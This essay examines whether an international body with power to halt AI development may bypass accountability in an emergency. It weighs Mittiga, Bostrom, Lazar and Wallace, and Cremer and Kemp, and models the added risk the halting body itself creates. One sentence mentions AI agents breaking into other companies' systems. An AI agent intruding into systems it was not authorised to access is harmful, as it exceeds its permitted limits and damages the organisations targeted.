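Some people argue that the usual ways of holding power to account don't suit the danger of extinction, because nobody would survive to punish those who failed to prevent it. They add that people must be alive to vote or enjoy rights, so survival comes before every other political good. Hearings and appeals also take time, and an uncontrollable AI system might be only weeks away. If a body with the power to halt AI waited to satisfy its critics, it might act too late to save the people its procedures exist to serve.

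Most people accept something similar in smaller emergencies. Firefighters may break down a door without asking the owner or waiting for a judge, but they have to explain themselves afterwards and they gain no right to the house.

### Safety as the foundation of legitimacy

Mittiga (2021) gives the most careful version of the claim about survival in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, which distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its citizens safe and can continue to do so. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept. Today that usually means respecting rights and democratic procedures, whereas in earlier centuries a ruler's religion or ancestry often mattered more.

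A government can normally provide both safety and accountability. When it can't, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because there can be "no democracy of desolation". Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court during the American Civil War, and democracies restricted movement and delayed elections during the Covid pandemic. People often accept such measures without concluding that the government has lost its right to rule.

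Mittiga presents this as a warning to prevent emergencies, and puts three limits on emergency power. It must be necessary, meaning nothing else would work at the required speed or scale. It must also have a reasonable chance of success, and be proportionate, going only as far as the crisis requires and only in the relevant areas of life. In addition, a government may not invoke a danger it is causing. In Mittiga's view, Chile's government had no right to impose martial law during the 2019 protests, because its own police violence had inflamed them and gentler measures were still available.

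Under these limits, a body that orders a halt would have to show that outside testing would not be enough, that its order would reach enough laboratories to reduce the danger, and that it restricted only the work that creates the danger. A six-month limit on the largest training runs might meet all three requirements. A halt that bound only half of the leading laboratories might fail the second requirement, however terrible extinction would be.

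Mittiga also permits emergency measures only against "serious and credible threats". Climate scientists largely agree that warming is such a threat, but AI experts disagree about whether the danger of extinction is credible. Somebody therefore has to judge the evidence before a halting body can use Mittiga's argument, so the argument cannot replace an evidence threshold.

A review of Mittiga's later book, *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises another difficulty. Every society lives with some crime and disorder, and how much is tolerable seems to depend on what citizens will accept. The same is true of extinction risk, since two people who both put the chance at 1% can disagree about whether that is an emergency. If citizens' acceptance helps determine what counts as unsafe, a halting body can't use safety to justify ignoring their acceptance.

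### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related argument, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can draw a ball but can't put it back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, nuclear physics would have been a black ball if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

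Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

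General protection would require much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. The argument's strongest point is that governments might have only hours or days after a dangerous discovery, which is too little time to build such a system. They also couldn't count on reaching agreement quickly once the danger was obvious. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

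Halting AI would at first take much less surveillance than Bostrom describes, because large clusters of specialised chips are easier to find than glass and batteries. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, work that takes 16 advanced chips today would take less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to track individual chips. A treaty could slow this fall by restricting research into better algorithms, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but inspectors would then have to watch researchers. The longer a halt lasts, the closer its enforcement may come to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

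Bostrom acknowledges that even a surveillance system that governments kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If fanatics captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system can operate, much like the three signatures in Buterin's scheme. Bostrom gives one reason for stronger surveillance and governance, to be weighed against reasons he does not examine. Citing the paper as proof that a halting body needs unchecked power overstates his argument.

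Even so, the hypothesis itself does not require accountability. Bostrom writes that, under the hypothesis, the institution need not limit itself to legitimate means, and that one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would in theory be enough.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. The state would have to stay in power to suppress dangerous technology, so it would have reason to crush dissent and blame scapegoats. The essay's claim that at least 15% of people would strongly resist is a guess. But governments have repeatedly killed their own citizens in enormous numbers, so the fear of such a state has more historical support than most fears about AI. The essay's alternative, faster progress so that people find antidotes to dangerous technologies sooner, is less convincing. It works only if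 each danger has an antidote that people can find in time, and nobody knows whether that is true of uncontrollable AI.

### What remains of accountability in an emergency

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace (2025) reject authoritarian responses to climate change, arguing that a crisis is not always an emergency. They argue that emergency powers are for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, because only then is a legislature unable to respond in the normal way. Governments have time to pass climate laws, so people who want to bypass legislatures must believe that democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot. Lazar and Wallace call this a refusal of democracy.

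They also warn against letting emergency powers become routine. Leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic used these powers repeatedly to get around political failure. By the time the parliament building burned in February 1933, ruling by decree seemed normal, which made it easier for the Nazis to have civil liberties suspended the next day.

In a constitutional democracy, officials may act first in an emergency, but they must then let others ratify and review what they did. They still owe the public reasons, legislatures and courts still have a role, and voters eventually judge the result. *The Bound Executive* (2021) uses evidence from the 2020 pandemic to challenge the belief that checks on leaders disappear in a crisis. Some of the deliberation can also happen beforehand. In British Columbia, officials fighting wildfires had sidelined the knowledge of the Tsilhqot'in people, who demanded an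 explanation. The province has since begun having local, regional and First Nations governments agree on emergency plans in advance. In an interview with Szombati in *Why Eco-Authoritarianism Is Not the Solution* (2025), Lazar and Wallace discussed how well-designed emergency legislation could still be useful.

Their point about information may matter even more for AI. Chinese officials who had to meet pollution targets sometimes switched off the monitors when pollution rose. A halting body that punished criticism would have the same trouble, because inspectors and laboratories would learn to report what it wanted to hear. It would then know less about whether companies were cheating and whether the halt was still needed.

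In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) replies that the two sides agree about most of this. Mittiga had already required emergency powers to be necessary, drawing partly on Lazar's earlier work, and had suggested transparency and accountability as further limits. Mittiga also denies supporting authoritarian regimes, and argues that little good evidence shows either democracies or autocracies to be better at reducing emissions. Mittiga proposes giving legal authority to citizens' assemblies, ideally with members chosen by lot. These assemblies might impose strict measures that some would call authoritarian, but by more democratic means.

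The two sides disagree about whether an emergency has to be sudden. Mittiga imagines scientists discovering an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century. Governments could prevent most of the harm, but only if they started immediately and worked together for decades. This would surely be an emergency, even though it is neither sudden nor brief.

Mittiga is right that a slow danger can justify drastic measures. But the asteroid example does not show that governments could skip the debate, since they would have years to pass the necessary laws and would find it hard to maintain support for decades without one. AI may leave much less time. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a disaster six to twelve months away. That was probably too little time to negotiate a new treaty, but a hearing of a few weeks would still have been possible. Governments had also been warned in 2023,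 when the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause. A government that still had no procedure three years later could not blame that entirely on the speed of AI.

### Harm from the response

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers who study human extinction have paid too little attention to response risk, the danger that a response to a feared catastrophe does harm of its own. Extreme powers are easier to justify when people are more afraid, and extinction is the greatest fear.

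Cremer and Kemp's best example is nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. The United States responded to that threat by letting the president alone order a nuclear attack and by building an unprecedented system of secrecy. The secrecy weakened democratic control of the armed forces, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that it did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for severity. This is weaker evidence, because poor preparation may lead to both more deaths and more use of emergency powers.

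Securitisation theory helps explain how this happens. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat to security, which moves it out of ordinary politics. Governments then find it easier to use emergency powers, and unelected military and intelligence officials are more likely to take control. Real threats can be securitised too, as nuclear weapons were, so the theory does not imply that the danger from AI is exaggerated. But if intelligence agencies take charge of the tests that justify a halt, outside scientists may be unable to check them, as happened with Curveball's claims about Iraq.

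In a related criticism, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They recommend paying less attention to the greatest possible harm and more to how people build and use AI. They searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, so the evidence has improved since. Their advice still suits a body that can order halts, because outsiders can test claims about how a particular model behaves but not claims about how bad extinction would be.

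None of this makes Cremer and Kemp opponents of a halt. They criticise other researchers for dismissing bans and moratoriums as unrealistic while taking worldwide surveillance seriously, and they suspect that a ban would often be simpler. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such measures before governments adopt them, and expect citizens to be more cautious than their leaders. That may be optimistic. Mittiga points out that voters and protesters have defeated even modest carbon taxes, so people may be less willing to support caution when they have to pay for it. Public review could therefore delay or prevent a halt, but Cremer and Kemp give some reason to think it could also lead to one.

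### The risk that a halting body adds

Under the earlier formula, a halt is worthwhile when p > C/(rL), where p is the probability of catastrophe without a halt, r the fraction by which the halt reduces it, C the lives lost through delay, and L the lives at stake. Counting future people in L pushes the required p towards zero. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. With that L, a twenty-year halt that led to 600 million deaths and cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile at any p above about one in 1.7 million.

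Hardly anyone could rule out a probability that low, for AI or for many other technologies. The formula would justify a six-month halt with agreed inspections, but also a permanent one that governments enforced by bombing data centres. Because it would justify every halt, it cannot help anyone tell good halts from bad ones.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that the halting body causes a catastrophe. Bombing data centres could start a nuclear war, and a body that controlled the world's most powerful computers could become a permanent dictatorship. Let q be the probability that the halting body causes a loss as great as L. Without a halt, the expected loss is still pL. With one, it is approximately (1 − r)pL + C + qL. The halt saves lives on average when

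p > C/(rL) + q/r.

In the earlier example, with 8 billion lives at stake, 1 million lost through delay and the risk cut by a tenth, the threshold was 0.125%. If q is 0.2%, then q/r is 2%, and the threshold rises to 2.125%, which is 17 times as high. The table shows the threshold for other illustrative values.

| Chance that the halting body causes an equal loss (q) | Halt cuts risk by 50% | Halt cuts risk by 10% | Halt cuts risk by 1% |
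|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 0.02% | 0.065% | 0.325% | 3.25% |
| 0.2% | 0.425% | 2.125% | 21.25% |
| 2% | 4.025% | 20.125% | Never worthwhile |

If the threshold rises from 0.125% to 2.125%, the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 exercise (0.38%) would no longer support the halt, but the median AI expert's (3%) still would.

The extra term q/r does not contain L. Counting trillions of future people makes the harm from delay negligible, but it leaves q/r unchanged, because a war or a permanent dictatorship could also deprive those people of their future. Someone who believes that the stakes are practically infinite should therefore care a great deal about how the halting body behaves, and should want it carefully controlled.

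Supporters of a halt can fairly object that q is a guess. Nobody can measure it any better than p, and for a three-month halt with agreed inspections it may be close to zero. People would also survive under a dictatorship, so some would count it as a smaller loss than extinction. Despotism is a danger without a halt too, since a company or government that won the race to superintelligence might use it to take power. So q should be the *extra* risk that the halting body creates, which could be negative. These are good reasons to dispute the value of q, but a body that publishes an estimate of the danger from AI should still publish one of the danger from itself, with its reasoning.

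### What urgency can excuse

Urgency is a reason to skip only the forms of accountability that would delay a halt. Some would delay it by weeks or months, while others would add almost no delay.

| Form of accountability | Delay before the halt starts | What urgency can excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' consent to a particular halt | Weeks to years | Acting before they can meet |
| Full hearing with expert witnesses | Weeks or months | Holding the hearing after the halt begins |
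| Published reasons | Hours | A few days to prepare the full evidence |
| Automatic expiry | None | Nothing |
| Later independent review | None | Nothing |
| Compensation for a wrongful halt | None | Nothing |

Suppose a proper hearing takes thirty days. If the danger might arrive sooner, the halting body can reasonably stop the training runs at once and hold the hearing during the halt. Urgency excuses those thirty days without a completed hearing. If there has still been no hearing after sixty days, the body needs another excuse. It should not be able to restart the thirty days by issuing a second emergency order on the same evidence.

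Governments may also have no time to vote on a particular halt, but they can consent beforehand, as in Buchanan and Keohane's precommitment regime. Bostrom's point about timing supports consenting early, because a world that waits for the emergency will have to improvise its safeguards. Bostrom also suggests that a surveillance project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project during a crisis. The same may be true of a body with the power to halt AI.

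Someone independent of the halting body also has to confirm that there is an emergency. The jurist Carl Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying. A halting body that decided this alone could excuse itself from any check it disliked. A separate panel could confirm or reject the claim of an emergency within a few days, using a test that governments had written beforehand.

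Bodies that halt AI work will often want to withhold their reasons, usually because the material is secret rather than because time is short. The remedy suggested after Iraq works here too, which is to let scientists chosen by the opponents inspect the secret material. That material may need to stay secret long after the emergency ends, so the right to inspect it should last as long as the secrecy.

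If the danger outlasts the expiry date, a vote can renew the halt. According to Mittiga, the Roman Senate regularly assessed dictators' powers and decided whether to renew them. But renewals can become routine. Mittiga notes that the threat of terrorism had sustained a continuous state of exception in the United States since 2001. This risk is another reason to tie each renewal to progress in the research.

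Reviewing a halt afterward and compensating the companies it affected could make officials too timid. An official who expects blame for every false alarm may ignore a real one. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time, as Buchanan and Keohane proposed for preventive war. Compensation is a harder problem, because AI companies have invested so much that a government might be unable to afford even a justified halt if it had to cover all their losses. Governments could cap the payments and make them from a fund that the companies had paid into beforehand. Neither problem justifies abolishing review or compensation in an emergency, because both happen after the order and don't delay it.

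### Whether strong review would let a catastrophe through

Some people who accept all this may still want weak review. Their best argument is that a tribunal that demands strong evidence will sometimes end a halt that was preventing a catastrophe. Judges often want proof of concrete harm, as they did in the collider cases, and AI companies can afford excellent lawyers. If the tribunal ends a necessary halt, everyone may die, but if it upholds a needless one, the next review can end it.

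Holding the hearing after the halt begins does not remove this danger, so it matters how often the tribunal would be wrong. Suppose that review reduces q from 0.2% to 0.1%, because officials who expect scrutiny are less likely to abuse their power. Suppose also that the tribunal wrongly ends one necessary halt in ten, so that r falls from 10% to 9%. Review then removes 0.1 percentage points of risk from the halting body, but adds back a hundredth of p. The two are equal when p is 10%. (This ignores the benefit of ending needless halts, which makes review somewhat more attractive.)

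With these numbers, the review is worth having if the danger is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey, but not if it is 25%, the median estimate among guests at the 2026 summit on existential risk. People who fear that strong review would be fatal may therefore be reasoning correctly from their own estimate of the danger. But other experts dispute that estimate, and a halting body that used it to excuse itself from review would be assuming the answer to the question the reviewers were supposed to examine.

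A better tribunal could narrow the disagreement by asking, as the trade judges did in the hormones case, whether the science is respectable and the reasoning coherent, without deciding whether the danger exists. If it wrongly ended only one necessary halt in fifty, and still halved q, review would be worthwhile at any p below 50%. But such a lenient tribunal might also catch less abuse. If it reduced q by only 0.05 percentage points, review would be worthwhile only at a p below 25%, and the median guest at the summit would be undecided. Someone with Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% would reject review in all these examples.

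Weak review can also allow a catastrophe, so people who fear extinction have at least as much reason as AI companies to want a right of appeal. A halting body may fail to act because companies have influenced its officials, or because a powerful member is protecting its own laboratory. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States or China could veto an order to pause a dangerous training run. If only companies could appeal, the tribunal would correct the halting body when it was too cautious but never when it was too lax. Scientists and governments should therefore be able to challenge a refusal to halt and get a decision as quickly as a company would.
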